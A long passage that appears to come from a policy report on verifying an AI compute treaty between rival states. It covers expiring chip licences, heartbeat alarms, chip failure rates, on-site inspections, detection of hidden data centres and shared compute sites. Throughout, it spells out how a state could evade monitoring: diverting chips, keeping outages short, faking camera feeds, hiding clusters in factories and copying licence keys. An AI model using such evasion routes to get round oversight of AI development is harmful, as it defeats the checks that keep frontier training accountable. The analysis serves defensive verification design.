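| Expiring licence | The chip stops unless it receives fresh permission | When a renewal request fails to arrive | Whoever controls renewal can stop the chips |

If inspectors checked the logs and collectors only every 90 days, 10,000 missing chips could finish the forbidden run three times before anyone noticed. The collector could shorten this delay by sending out the number of silent chips once a day. That number fits in three bytes, so the message could leak little secret information.

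### Licences that run out

Petrie describes the off-switch as a deadman's switch, which stops a chip unless permission keeps arriving. The switch has to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Each security block on the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs a licence that works only for that number.

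O'Gara and colleagues describe a simpler version with one licence per chip. Each licence names its chip, so it won't work on any other. It also carries a number that must be higher than the last licence's, so the Prover can't use it twice.

Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, which leaves time to carry them to a site on storage devices if the network fails. The same method could work for a permanently offline site. With 10,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, the random numbers would take up 1.6 GB and the signatures sent back about 6.4 GB, and both would fit on a memory stick.

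Because licences expire, a Prover that has diverted chips must either request new licences for them, which reveals that they still work, or let them stop working. In Petrie's design, the allowance also resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a chip that someone unplugs and moves arrives with none.

Without that feature, a missing chip could keep working until its licence ran out. If 10,000 chips vanished with seven days left on their licences, they could do about a quarter of the forbidden run, and 42,000 chips could finish it. A state that seized all one million of its chips could do the work of 24 such runs. Long licences therefore protect much better against the theft of a small part of the fleet than against a sudden breakout with all of it.

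A state has good reason to refuse a shutdown switch that its rival controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a controllable pause button and relies on a trusted authority to control renewal. The two rivals have no authority that both trust. If the Verifier issued the licences, it could shut down a million accelerators within days, during a war or a trade dispute, by not renewing them.

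An attacker could target even an honest issuer. Petrie notes that destroying every copy of the issuing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping backups in several places. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could be designed to run only near trusted landmarks. Whoever operates the landmarks could then stop the chips from running too.

Baker and colleagues outline a compromise in which the Prover grants the licences and the Verifier only observes. A small set of the Prover's chips, known to the Verifier, would approve every request. The Verifier would monitor all communication with those chips, through a network tap or by controlling physical access. The Prover would not need its rival's permission to license a chip, but the Verifier would see every licence it granted. Sabotaging the licensing chips could still cut off the supply of licences, so they suggest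 storing backups in highly secure places, in a way the Verifier can confirm.

Suppose the Prover has registered a million chips and reported 4,500 of them dead, but the Verifier receives licence requests from all one million. The Verifier then knows that the chips reported dead are still in use. It would also notice requests from unregistered chips, provided that their manufacturer had built in the licence check.

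The arrangement fails if the Prover has a second copy of the issuing key, because a hidden licensor could then issue licenses to any number of hidden chips. Both states would have to watch the key's creation and protect the chips that hold it. The Verifier also gives up the power to stop a forbidden run, but the illustrative treaty requires only that the Verifier find out about it.

### How often chips really die

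A chip going dark is a useful sign of diversion only if chips seldom go dark for other reasons. If 9% of a million chips failed each year, 90,000 would go dark. Diverting 10,000 more would raise the total to 100,000, an increase of only 11%, which the Prover could blame on a bad batch.

The 9% figure counts interruptions to training as destroyed chips, though an interruption does not necessarily destroy a chip. Of the 419 failures in the Meta training run mentioned earlier, 148 were in the GPUs and 72 in their memory, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. Over a year, those two kinds of failure would affect 9% of the chips. Only three of the 419 needed significant manual work, and Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a rough estimate of five minutes for a job to recover.

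Permanent failures appear to be far rarer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which runs Delta. Staff there replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year. In an earlier version of that research, Cui and colleagues found uncorrectable memory errors on 6 of 848 GPUs over 855 days, or about 0.3% a year for this one type of fault. They thought staff had probably replaced those 6 GPUs.

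| What the rate counts | Yearly rate | Chips per million | Increase if the Prover diverts 10,000 | Increase if it diverts 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and memory failures that interrupted Meta's run | 9% | 90,000 | 11% | 0.9% |
| GPUs that staff replaced | 0.45% | 4,500 | 222% | 18% |

The lower rate is the right one for chips that never return to service, but it is based on about five replacements a year. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than those in a frontier data centre. Its A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s, which were still new, only a fifth. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the supplier, but needing repair doesn't mean a chip is permanently lost either.

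Chips that go silent only temporarily are a separate problem. Cui and colleagues found that the average GPU server on Delta was available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, 5,000 chips in a fleet of a million would be out of service at any moment, several times the 800 that could complete a forbidden run in a year. Some of them could still answer a heartbeat, because a server counts as unavailable while it finishes old jobs before a restart.

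With a failure rate of 0.45% a year in a fleet of one million chips, diverting 10,000 chips would be obvious, but diverting 800 might not be. If the true rate could be anywhere between 0.4% and 0.5%, the expected number of failures is uncertain by 1,000 chips a year. The Prover also supplies the failure history, so it could overstate its failures from the first year onward and divert chips later without changing the reported trend.

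### Producing the dead chips

The Verifier can avoid this problem by counting dead chips instead of estimating how many should have died. The Prover would have to hand over every chip it reports dead, so that inspectors could identify it and watch its destruction. A Prover that had diverted 800 chips would be 800 short, whatever the failure rate. Inspectors would receive about 12 chips a day if 4,500 failed each year, and nearly 250 a day if 90,000 did.

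The deadline matters because the Prover could go on using a chip after reporting it dead. If it used 4,500 such chips for about 64 days each before handing them over, it would have the roughly 290,000 chip-days the forbidden run needs, so the deadline must be shorter than 64 days. A 14-day deadline would limit the Prover to at most 63,000 chip-days, or about a fifth of a run. At the 9% rate, the deadline would have to be about three days.

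Repairs complicate the count because they can take chips off site. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports that most GPUs with one type of processor failure have to go back to the maker. Such chips should travel under seal, and the maker should return either the chip or its remains. A dead chip may be unable to sign a message to prove its identity, so a Prover could submit a replica with a copied serial number. To make this harder, the states could photograph distinctive marks on each chip when they register it.

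Avellar and Grunewald propose a related check on chips that still work. An exporting government would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. Rival states could use a jointly guarded depot instead. Meeting the deadline is evidence that a chip was in the country, but the chip could have come from a secret data centre a few hours' drive from the depot. The Verifier should therefore read each chip's counters when the chip arrives.

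### When to raise the alarm

The time allowed for a silence should depend on how much forbidden work it could hide. Suppose the Verifier wants an alarm by the time a tenth of the run could be complete, which is 29,000 chip-days:

- 10,000 silent chips would reach that point in about three days.
- 100,000 would reach it in seven hours.
- A million would reach it in 42 minutes.

Hourly heartbeats are frequent enough for the first two cases. If the whole fleet went silent, the first missed heartbeat would be alarm enough.

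Small groups of chips will often go silent together for innocent reasons. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba data showing that each month 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail, and 0.051% of those switches suffer critical errors or crashes. If a million accelerators each had their own link and every 128 shared a switch, about 19 links would fail each day, and about four times a month a switch failure would cut off 128 chips at once. Alibaba connects each server to two switches to avoid this, and a treaty could require the same.

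Whole sites go down too. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, one of them after a tornado disturbed the power supply. If the illustrative fleet occupied 100 sites that failed at the same rate, there would be an outage almost every day. The Verifier can't treat every outage as a violation, but it can insist on reading the counters afterwards.

A Prover might also keep every outage short enough to avoid an alarm. If 10,000 chips went dark for two days each week, they could finish the forbidden run in about 100 days. The states should therefore add up silent time across outages instead of resetting the count whenever the chips come back.

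The running total should include only silent time that has not been explained by a counter reading or a recovered chip. A total of all silent time would be useless because, with 5,000 chips out of service at any moment, it would reach 1.8 million chip-days a year, enough for six forbidden runs.

These thresholds would suit the illustrative case. The 48 hours come from Delta, where emptying and restarting a server could take that long.

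| Silence | Rule |
|---|---|
| One chip, up to 48 hours | Read its counters when it returns |
| One chip, over 48 hours | Treat it as dead, and require the Prover to produce it within 14 days |
| About 100 chips at once | Require the Prover to identify the failed equipment within a day |
| 10,000 chips at once | Demand an immediate explanation, and send inspectors if the chips are not back within three days |
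| Repeated outages | Investigate when unexplained silence reaches 29,000 chip-days in a year |

No rule of this kind can stop a breakout. If all one million chips went dark at once, they could finish the forbidden run in seven hours, probably before any inspector reached a data centre.

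## Inspections that chips cannot replace

The Verifier can notice a missing heartbeat only if it knows about the chip and the chip was built to send one. This kind of check misses three groups of accelerators, so people have to look for them in person.

| Gap | Why a better chip doesn't help | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made without the feature | Owners already have millions of them | Count them, seal them in place and watch the exits |
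| Chips never declared | The Verifier expects no message from them | Compare the count with factory and sales records, and visit suspect sites at short notice |
| Chips altered after installation | An altered chip can send perfect messages | Remove random samples for examination |

Chips without the feature would be the main problem at first, since replacing them could take four to eight years.

### The count at entry

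A chip missed in the first count may never be monitored. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, within two years. The largest sites could usually stay where they are, while clusters below 1,000 would move into shared, monitored buildings. Governments might pay owners to bring in their chips, including broken ones that could be repaired.

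This order makes sense for clusters working alone. Under the illustrative limit, a cluster of 1,000 chips could complete only about 3% of the forbidden run by day 10, as could a cluster of 100 chips by day 100. But a hundred clusters of just over 100 chips each, training together, could finish the run around day 29, ten weeks before the deadline for finding them.

The Verifier needs an independent total to check the Prover's declaration. Suppose factory and customs records show that the Prover has acquired 1,060,000 accelerators and destroyed 50,000. It should have 1,010,000 left. If it declares 1,000,000, the missing 10,000 are enough for the forbidden run. Even an error of 800 in the records could hide enough accelerators for a slower run.

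Sales records are probably not that reliable. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Legal sales are also hard to follow because chips pass through server makers and distributors to many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample through shipping documents and warehouse logs, but they expect document checks alone to catch only evaders of low to moderate sophistication.

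Nuclear inspectors can sometimes test a declaration against the material. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) indicated that it had done so more than once. An ordinary AI chip keeps no comparable trace of its past work, so a state that trained a model before inspectors counted its chips could hand them over without exposing the training.

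### Custody from factory to destruction

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They conclude that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. Chips that are easier to make might eventually be enough for a forbidden run, but a factory for them would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

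Between rivals, a declared factory that makes more chips than it reports is a more immediate danger. Suppose a factory processes 20,000 silicon wafers a year, each with room for 60 accelerator dies, and reports that half the dies work, for a total of 600,000 accelerators. If 51% actually work, it has another 12,000, enough for the forbidden run. Inspectors therefore have to count the defective dies and watch their destruction. They could also compare the number of finished accelerators with deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since each accelerator needs several stacks of it.

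From there, both states should sign for each chip whenever it moves, whether to a server maker, a data centre, a repair shop or the place where it is destroyed. Both states would also put seals on shipments.

Seals and cameras keep the count valid between visits. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The Prover's million accelerators would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, so sealing every server would take over five times as many seals as the IAEA uses. If the chips were in racks of 72, sealing every rack would take about 14,000. Scher and Thiergart want cameras mainly to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, so the cameras can face the exits, where they reveal little about the work inside.

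Both tools need people to look after them. If a tenth of the 470 daily failures required someone to open a rack, the Prover would break a seal at each of its 100 sites about every other day. The Verifier would need staff nearby to witness the repair and apply a new seal. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a company could use AI to fake a video feed, so inspectors should regularly compare recordings with what they find on site.

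### Taking servers away

Seals may not reveal a skilled attack, so the Verifier also needs to remove some hardware for examination. It should take whole servers, since some attacks leave the accelerator intact.

This makes the sample larger than it first appears. Under the earlier formula, the Verifier needed 598 inspections to find 10,000 altered chips with a test that works half the time. But the Prover could put all its altered chips in just 1,250 servers. If the test either catches or misses a whole server, the Verifier needs to inspect 598 servers, containing 4,784 chips, rather than the 75 servers that would supply about 600 chips. Most of the chips could return to service after a non-destructive examination. If the laboratory destroyed them all, replacing the accelerators would cost about $144 million.

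### One visit to a declared site

Suppose the Verifier chooses a site with 10,000 accelerators in 1,250 servers, arranged in 250 racks. The visit might go like this:

1. *Access.* The Verifier names the site, and the Prover has 24 hours to admit the team. No hardware may leave during that time, and cameras watch the exits. The Prover could still stop a training run and delete the model, so the team is mainly checking the hardware.
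2. *Documents.* Avellar and Grunewald recommend getting the rack map, serial numbers, delivery records and escorts' credentials in advance. The Prover should also have given the Verifier a hash of the map and serial numbers each month, so that it can't rewrite them after learning of the visit.
3. *Choice of racks.* The team counts all 250 racks. It then picks 36 servers from across them, using a random number to which both states contributed. If the Prover has moved 800 chips elsewhere and left 100 dummy servers, the sample will include at least one dummy about 95% of the time.
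4. *Matching identities.* Inspectors compare each label with the register and each chip's distinctive marks with a photograph from its registration. They connect a computer directly to the server, ask the chip to sign a fresh random number, and run a short public test program. Older chips may lack a usable key, so for them the photograph and the test matter more. The non-working replicas in the alleged Super Micro scheme would fail the test.
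5. *Selection of samples.* The team draws two of the 36 servers at random and sends them to a jointly guarded laboratory under both states' seals. The Prover keeps the storage drives and installs registered replacements.
6. *Protection of secrets.* Before anyone touches the 36 servers, the Prover moves its work off them and clears their memory. This interrupts 3% of the site. Inspectors follow an agreed route, leave their phones outside and use instruments that both states have checked. The Prover's staff take any photographs, and each side keeps a copy.
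7. *Refusal.* If the Prover blocks access, inspectors stay at the exits while the two governments try to agree on another way to check the site. Chips inside could do about 3.4% of the forbidden run each day, so this cannot go on for long.

Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a Prover who refuses an inspection has committed a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make the refusal itself a breach. But an honest Prover might refuse because of a fire or a military emergency. The treaty could avoid arguments about motives by treating all the site's chip time since its last successful inspection as unexplained. After 90 days, that would be 900,000 chip-days, enough for three forbidden runs.

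An inspection that finds nothing wrong is good evidence about one site, but it cannot show that the whole fleet is compliant. If the Prover took eight chips from each of its 100 sites, it would have 800 chips for a year-long run, and each site would contain only one dummy server. Checking a sample of 36 servers at a site would find the dummy less than 3% of the time. Visits therefore have to supplement the electronic checks on every chip.

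Most of these steps need no new technology, but nobody has yet combined them on this scale. Ansari cites a framework whose highest level of AI auditing includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers judged that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

### What happened to New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, shows what regular inspections can achieve and how easily they can end. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and covers hid the warheads' design while inspectors counted the warheads on a missile.

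Eighteen visits a year would be too few for the Prover's 100 data centres. If all the altered chips were at one site, inspectors visiting 18 different sites at random would have an 18% chance of reaching it during the year, and about a 1.4% chance during a 29-day run. Scher and colleagues propose initially giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which is more realistic for the largest sites.

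New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended participation in February 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while Washington sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also halted the required data exchanges, although both sides said they still observed the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

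The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the White House knew of no agreement to keep observing the treaty's terms, and that China refused to join disarmament talks "at this stage". On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, and *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it set no timetable for the dialogue.

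The two countries therefore went without inspections for almost six years of the treaty. Satellites could still monitor missile silos and submarine bases, and large nuclear forces take years to build. An AI treaty could not work with such a gap, because a forbidden run could take only a month.

### How chips differ from warheads and uranium

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. A nuclear plant handles much of its material as powder, liquid or gas, so its records always contain measurement error. Accelerators are separate objects that inspectors can number individually.

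An exact count is less useful for chips than for nuclear material. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It aims to detect the loss of the most readily usable material within about a month. For accelerators, the comparable quantity is 290,000 chip-days, which measures use rather than possession. Inspectors could therefore count all million chips in their racks while 10,000 of them train a forbidden model.

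Uranium enrichment can also leave particles that inspectors find on a swab years later, but a room that once held a training cluster has no such residue. Once the training run is finished, the Prover can copy the model onto a drive, so finding the chips doesn't recover the model.

### Finding hidden sites

The search for hidden data centres usually starts with cooling and electricity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs roughly 10 megawatts, including servers and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above this size but may miss smaller ones.

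| Chips at one site | Power | Time to finish the forbidden run | Visible cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
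| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt boundary is based on the results of one image classifier. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

The boundary also holds only if nobody is trying to hide, so it is a poor guide to a rival state. A Prover could generate its own electricity, or put the chips inside a large factory. Cooling towers are normal there, since 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026)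 examines underwater sites, whose feasibility for training large models remains unclear. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a Prover actively conceals its sites, the Verifier cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

Many such sites could be missing from public records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. It has traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown.

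Epoch looked for large facilities using public sources, so a government should be able to locate more than 15%. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because the upper estimate for smuggled H100s is almost as large as the whole Chinese total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. A year-long forbidden run needs only 0.08% of those chips.

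Detecting hidden sites fails before the other checks because it depends on the size of the site. A smaller site is harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to search. Monitoring a known chip, by contrast, works in much the same way whether a violation takes 10,000 chips or 100. Even if the Prover puts 10,000 chips in one place, the illustrative violation is at the edge of what satellites can find. If the Prover could wait a year, it would need only 800 chips, which would draw less than a megawatt. After three years of better algorithms, about 370 chips could train an equally capable model in 29 days.

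### People who might talk

Below about 1,000 chips, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on supply-chain records, inspections, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and cooling engineers as well as AI researchers, and any of them might report it.

The chance that someone will report a site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one will is 87% with 200 people and 26% with 30. These figures may be too high, because they assume that people decide independently, while a state can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once.

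The secret Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments got their first detailed inside account of it only in 1989, when the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik defected. The Soviet Union had signed the ban on such weapons 17 years earlier. A whistleblower could expose a forbidden training run much sooner, but the Verifier can't count on hearing from one within 29 days.

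Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting channels, so that staff can report violations without publishing their employer's secrets. Inspectors could also interview a cooling engineer and a hardware supplier separately about the same building and look for contradictions. The results of these interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse improved lie-detection technology.

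Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's permission, but their evidence is hard to use in public. Revealing an intercepted message or a human informant could end access to that source, and other countries may not believe an accusation without proof. A yearly quota of visits that require no stated reason, including to undeclared sites, would let the Verifier follow up a tip without explaining where it came from.

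## Moving the compute to joint or neutral sites

A visiting inspector cannot know what happened in a data centre the day before. The two states could avoid this by putting their large-scale compute where people from both sides are always present. The WireTap attack took 45 minutes to extract a key, and anyone who wanted that long alone with a server would have to get past a guard who works for the rival.

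There are four main ways to arrange this:

- *A joint site.* Both states run one data centre together, on the territory of one of them.
- *A third-country site.* They run it together in another country.
- *Matched sites.* Each state hosts an equal number of the other's chips.
- *National sites with foreign staff.* Each state keeps its chips at home, and the rival's inspectors live beside them.

The table shows a plausible division of control.

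| Arrangement | Land, police and power | Building and network | Chips and repairs | Keys to the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint site | One of the two states | Both guard the doors and monitor the cables | Either side's technicians, with the other side watching | Each model's owner, or both for a shared model |
| Third-country site | The third country | Both guard the doors and monitor the cables | Either side's technicians, with the other side watching | Each model's owner, or both for a shared model |
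| Matched sites | The rival of the chips' owner | The host guards the perimeter and monitors the cables, and the owner guards the halls | The owner's technicians, with the host watching | The chips' owner |
| National sites with foreign staff | The chips' owner | The owner runs both, and the rival watches the doors and cables | The owner's technicians, with the rival watching | The chips' owner |

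Rivals could use a site in a third country even if they accept no neutral inspector, because the host would only provide the site and neither state would have to believe anything it reports. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country may be one of the best places for sensitive checks, and they expect a small verification site to give its host little power. They also suggest using several countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close the only site.

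Moving all the compute would be harder. The two million chips in the illustrative case need about 2 gigawatts, nearly a third of Switzerland's average electricity consumption. The states would also have to choose the operator carefully, because a site in a neutral country would not be neutral if an American cloud company ran it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson et al., 2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and concluded that a local site does not guarantee sovereignty if a foreign company runs it, because the company may have to obey its own government.

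Keeping foreign staff at national sites has the best arms-control precedent. Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors at a time lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and their Soviet counterparts lived beside a plant in Utah. This lasted 13 years, through the collapse of the Soviet Union. Posting 30 inspectors at each of the Prover's 100 data centres would take 3,000 people. The inspectors at Votkinsk mainly had to check whether a vehicle leaving the plant could contain a banned missile, but inspectors at a data centre could not recognise a forbidden training run from the gate.

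### Protecting models from the host and the partner

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes that a hostile state will spend years trying to get close to an AI laboratory's models, but a joint site would give that state's employees permission to enter.

The standard requires models to be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated computers that run only approved code and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. The racks are shielded to keep electromagnetic signals from escaping. At a joint site, each state could have its own enclave in a separate hall, with its own staff inside and the rival's guards outside. The standard also requires people to work in pairs and allows only those with the highest clearance unescorted access. Neither state could vouch for the other's staff, so each pair would need one person from each state.

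Repairs would test this separation every day. At the failure rate used earlier, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 94 failures a day. If a tenth required someone to open a server, the owner would have to clear the memory and both sides would then have to witness the repair, about nine times a day. Harack and colleagues suggest a jointly secured workshop where both states can examine hardware at the same time, since neither would want its rival to test a part alone. They don't know how much having inspectors present for all hardware work would slow a data centre.

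The draft standard requires each enclave to be in a single building. Because outgoing data is limited, larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may make training across several sites infeasible. Developers would dislike that restriction, but it would let the Verifier check most runs one building at a time.

The host can hide spying devices in the building. In 1985, the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding listening devices in the structure, parts of which Soviet workers had made off site. The building did not open fully until 2000, after American workers had rebuilt its top floors. A state that puts valuable models on its rival's territory would therefore want to supply the materials and do the construction itself. Harack and colleagues add that even if the owner guards the building, as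 with an embassy, the host can restrict which people and equipment reach it and can monitor signals coming out.

*Data embassies* rely on the host country's legal promise not to enter. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a Luxembourg data centre, where the data has immunity similar to an embassy's. This has worked, but Luxembourg is an ally with little reason to break in. Stored copies can also stay encrypted, whereas a model has to be decrypted inside the chips to run.

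### If one side seizes the site, cuts the power or leaves

Suppose each state moves 100,000 of its chips to a joint site. If the host seized the site and could use all 200,000, it could finish the forbidden run in 35 hours. It would also have taken $3 billion worth of its rival's chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to erase or destroy any device in the building that can hold data. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, erasing the only copy of a model trained at the treaty limit would waste about $14 million of compute. Neither state would need to hesitate long over that expense, though the research behind the model could be worth much more.

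The result of a seizure depends on the arrangement:

- At a *joint site*, the host gains chips and its partner loses them. Two joint sites of equal size, one in each country, would reduce this imbalance.
- At a *third-country site*, neither state can easily recover its chips. The host might give in to pressure from one of them, or be unable to defend the site.
- With *matched sites*, both states can seize chips. If the seized chips still work, each ends up with as many as before, so the exchange deters nobody. If they stop working, both states lose.
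- At *national sites*, the owner only has to expel the inspectors. It keeps all its chips, and its rival learns at once that something is wrong.

Harack and colleagues see the danger of losing chips as an advantage, because it gives a state with compute at these sites a reason to stay in the agreement. They suggest that rivals could gradually increase the share of compute they place there, in step with each other. But the share has to be very large to delay a breakout. A state that kept 100,000 working chips under its own control could finish the forbidden run in about three days. Ensuring 29 days' warning would require the state to move 99% of its chips and keep only 10,000.

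Cutting the power is a milder form of pressure. The host could shut a site down during a trade dispute and call it a grid failure. On-site generators would help, but a large site could not store enough fuel to run on them indefinitely. The batteries in the secure enclosures would eventually run down too, so each device should erase its keys while it still has power. The owner would then need copies of the keys at home to restart.

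The industrial park at Kaesong in North Korea is one of the closest precedents for a site that two hostile states ran together. South Korea supplied the companies and electricity, and North Korea supplied the land and workers. In 2013, North Korea withdrew its 53,000 workers, closing the park for five months. Shared profits had kept the park running for over a decade, but they did not protect it from a dispute unrelated to the park. In 2016, South Korea suspended operations after the North conducted a nuclear test and launched a rocket. Within about a day, the North expelled the South Korean managers and froze the companies' assets, and the South cut off the power.

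The states would need to agree in advance on rules for an orderly withdrawal. The chips should be shut down as soon as a state gives notice, because 200,000 chips left running through a 90-day notice period could complete about 60 forbidden runs. Once both states had checked that no shared models remained in memory, each could remove its chips while the other watched.

### What the chips no longer have to do

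If both sides keep staff permanently on site, those staff can gather much of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas remote location checks would probably need new chips or an added processor.

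| Requirement | With both sides present | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote location checks | Unnecessary | Staff can see where the chip is |
| Heartbeats | Mostly unnecessary | Staff can investigate a silent rack within minutes |
| Resistance to tampering by the owner | Much reduced | The owner gets no time alone with the chip |
| Resistance to tampering by the host | Still needed for models on foreign soil | A host that seizes the site has unlimited time |
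| Protection of models | Greater than before | The rival's staff work nearby |
| Proof of what is running | Still needed | A guard can't see what a chip is computing |
| Detection of Trojans | Still needed | The change is already in the chip when it arrives |

The effect on tamper resistance depends on which country the site is in. At a national site, the main danger is that the owner will falsify the chips' records, and the rival's staff can help prevent that. With matched sites, the chips are in the Verifier's country, so their owner can hardly take them to its own laboratory. But the Verifier could seize them and try to extract the models in its laboratory. Matched sites therefore do more to prevent secret tampering by the owner, but they need chips that can withstand physical attacks by the host. Today's accelerators are poorly suited to this because their makers don't claim to protect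 against such attacks.

The most important remaining requirement for the illustrative treaty is proof of what is running. For that, the states would still need network taps, power sensors or workload records, and a trusted cluster to rerun samples. Having the cluster in the same building would help because, as Harack and colleagues point out, the models would never have to leave the site for checking. Repeated visits by the rival's staff would also make tampering with the monitoring equipment easier to notice.

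### Compute that never moves

None of this reveals compute that the Prover has hidden elsewhere. Even if both states moved every declared chip to neutral territory, 800 undeclared chips could still complete the forbidden run in a year.

Relocation simplifies the rule. If a treaty bans all large clusters outside the shared sites, inspectors who find one don't have to work out what it is computing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes this approach with monitored national facilities. Inspectors would still have to find any forbidden cluster, which is difficult when the sites are small.

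Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable today, since the members of a shared institution can normally see how it uses what they contribute. They don't say the same of an agreement that a joint project will be the only one of its kind, because that requires banning rival projects and verifying the ban.

A joint laboratory might even help a state that has hidden chips. The state's researchers would learn better training methods at the laboratory and could use them at home. If they learned to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a hidden cluster would finish the training in a third of the time.

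### What happened to earlier shared facilities

Knowledge can leak from a joint project, as it did in uranium enrichment. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, through what became the company Urenco. A few years later, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. The partners have since adopted stricter arrangements, and a French plant now uses the same centrifuge technology on "black box" terms, which let the operator run the machines without learning how to make them. Matched sites need similar terms, but a host that seized a data centre would no longer respect them.

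Owning a share of a foreign plant also doesn't guarantee access to what it produces. In the 1970s, Iran bought an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a company with a uranium enrichment plant in France. After its 1979 revolution, Iran entered a long dispute with France and never received any enriched uranium. A state that kept chips in another country would run a similar risk, and its models might be there too.

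The IAEA's fuel bank is a more encouraging precedent for a third-country site. Kazakhstan hosts 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the agency owns and keeps in reserve for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. The bank took 13 years to set up, from the first funding offer in 2006 to the uranium's delivery in 2019. No country is known to have drawn on it, so nobody has tested it in a crisis. Stored uranium is also much easier to share than a working data centre, since it contains no secrets and needs no daily repairs.

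Shared scientific laboratories have a mixed record of surviving political conflict. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, while the International Space Station kept operating with Russian and American crews. One likely reason is that the station's halves depend on each other, with the Russian side providing much of the propulsion and the American side much of the power. The designers of a joint data centre could copy this, for example by having each state supply parts that the other can't easily replace. That would discourage either state from seizing the site, but it would also let either one shut it down by withholding spare parts.

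Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers such laboratories a poor precedent for AI because they were mainly scientific and had no significant military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset that each side would try to steal. Belfield concludes that a joint US-Chinese project is "neither feasible nor desirable" and recommends one between the United States and its allies. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter, whose partners share costs and technology under American leadership, a better precedent.

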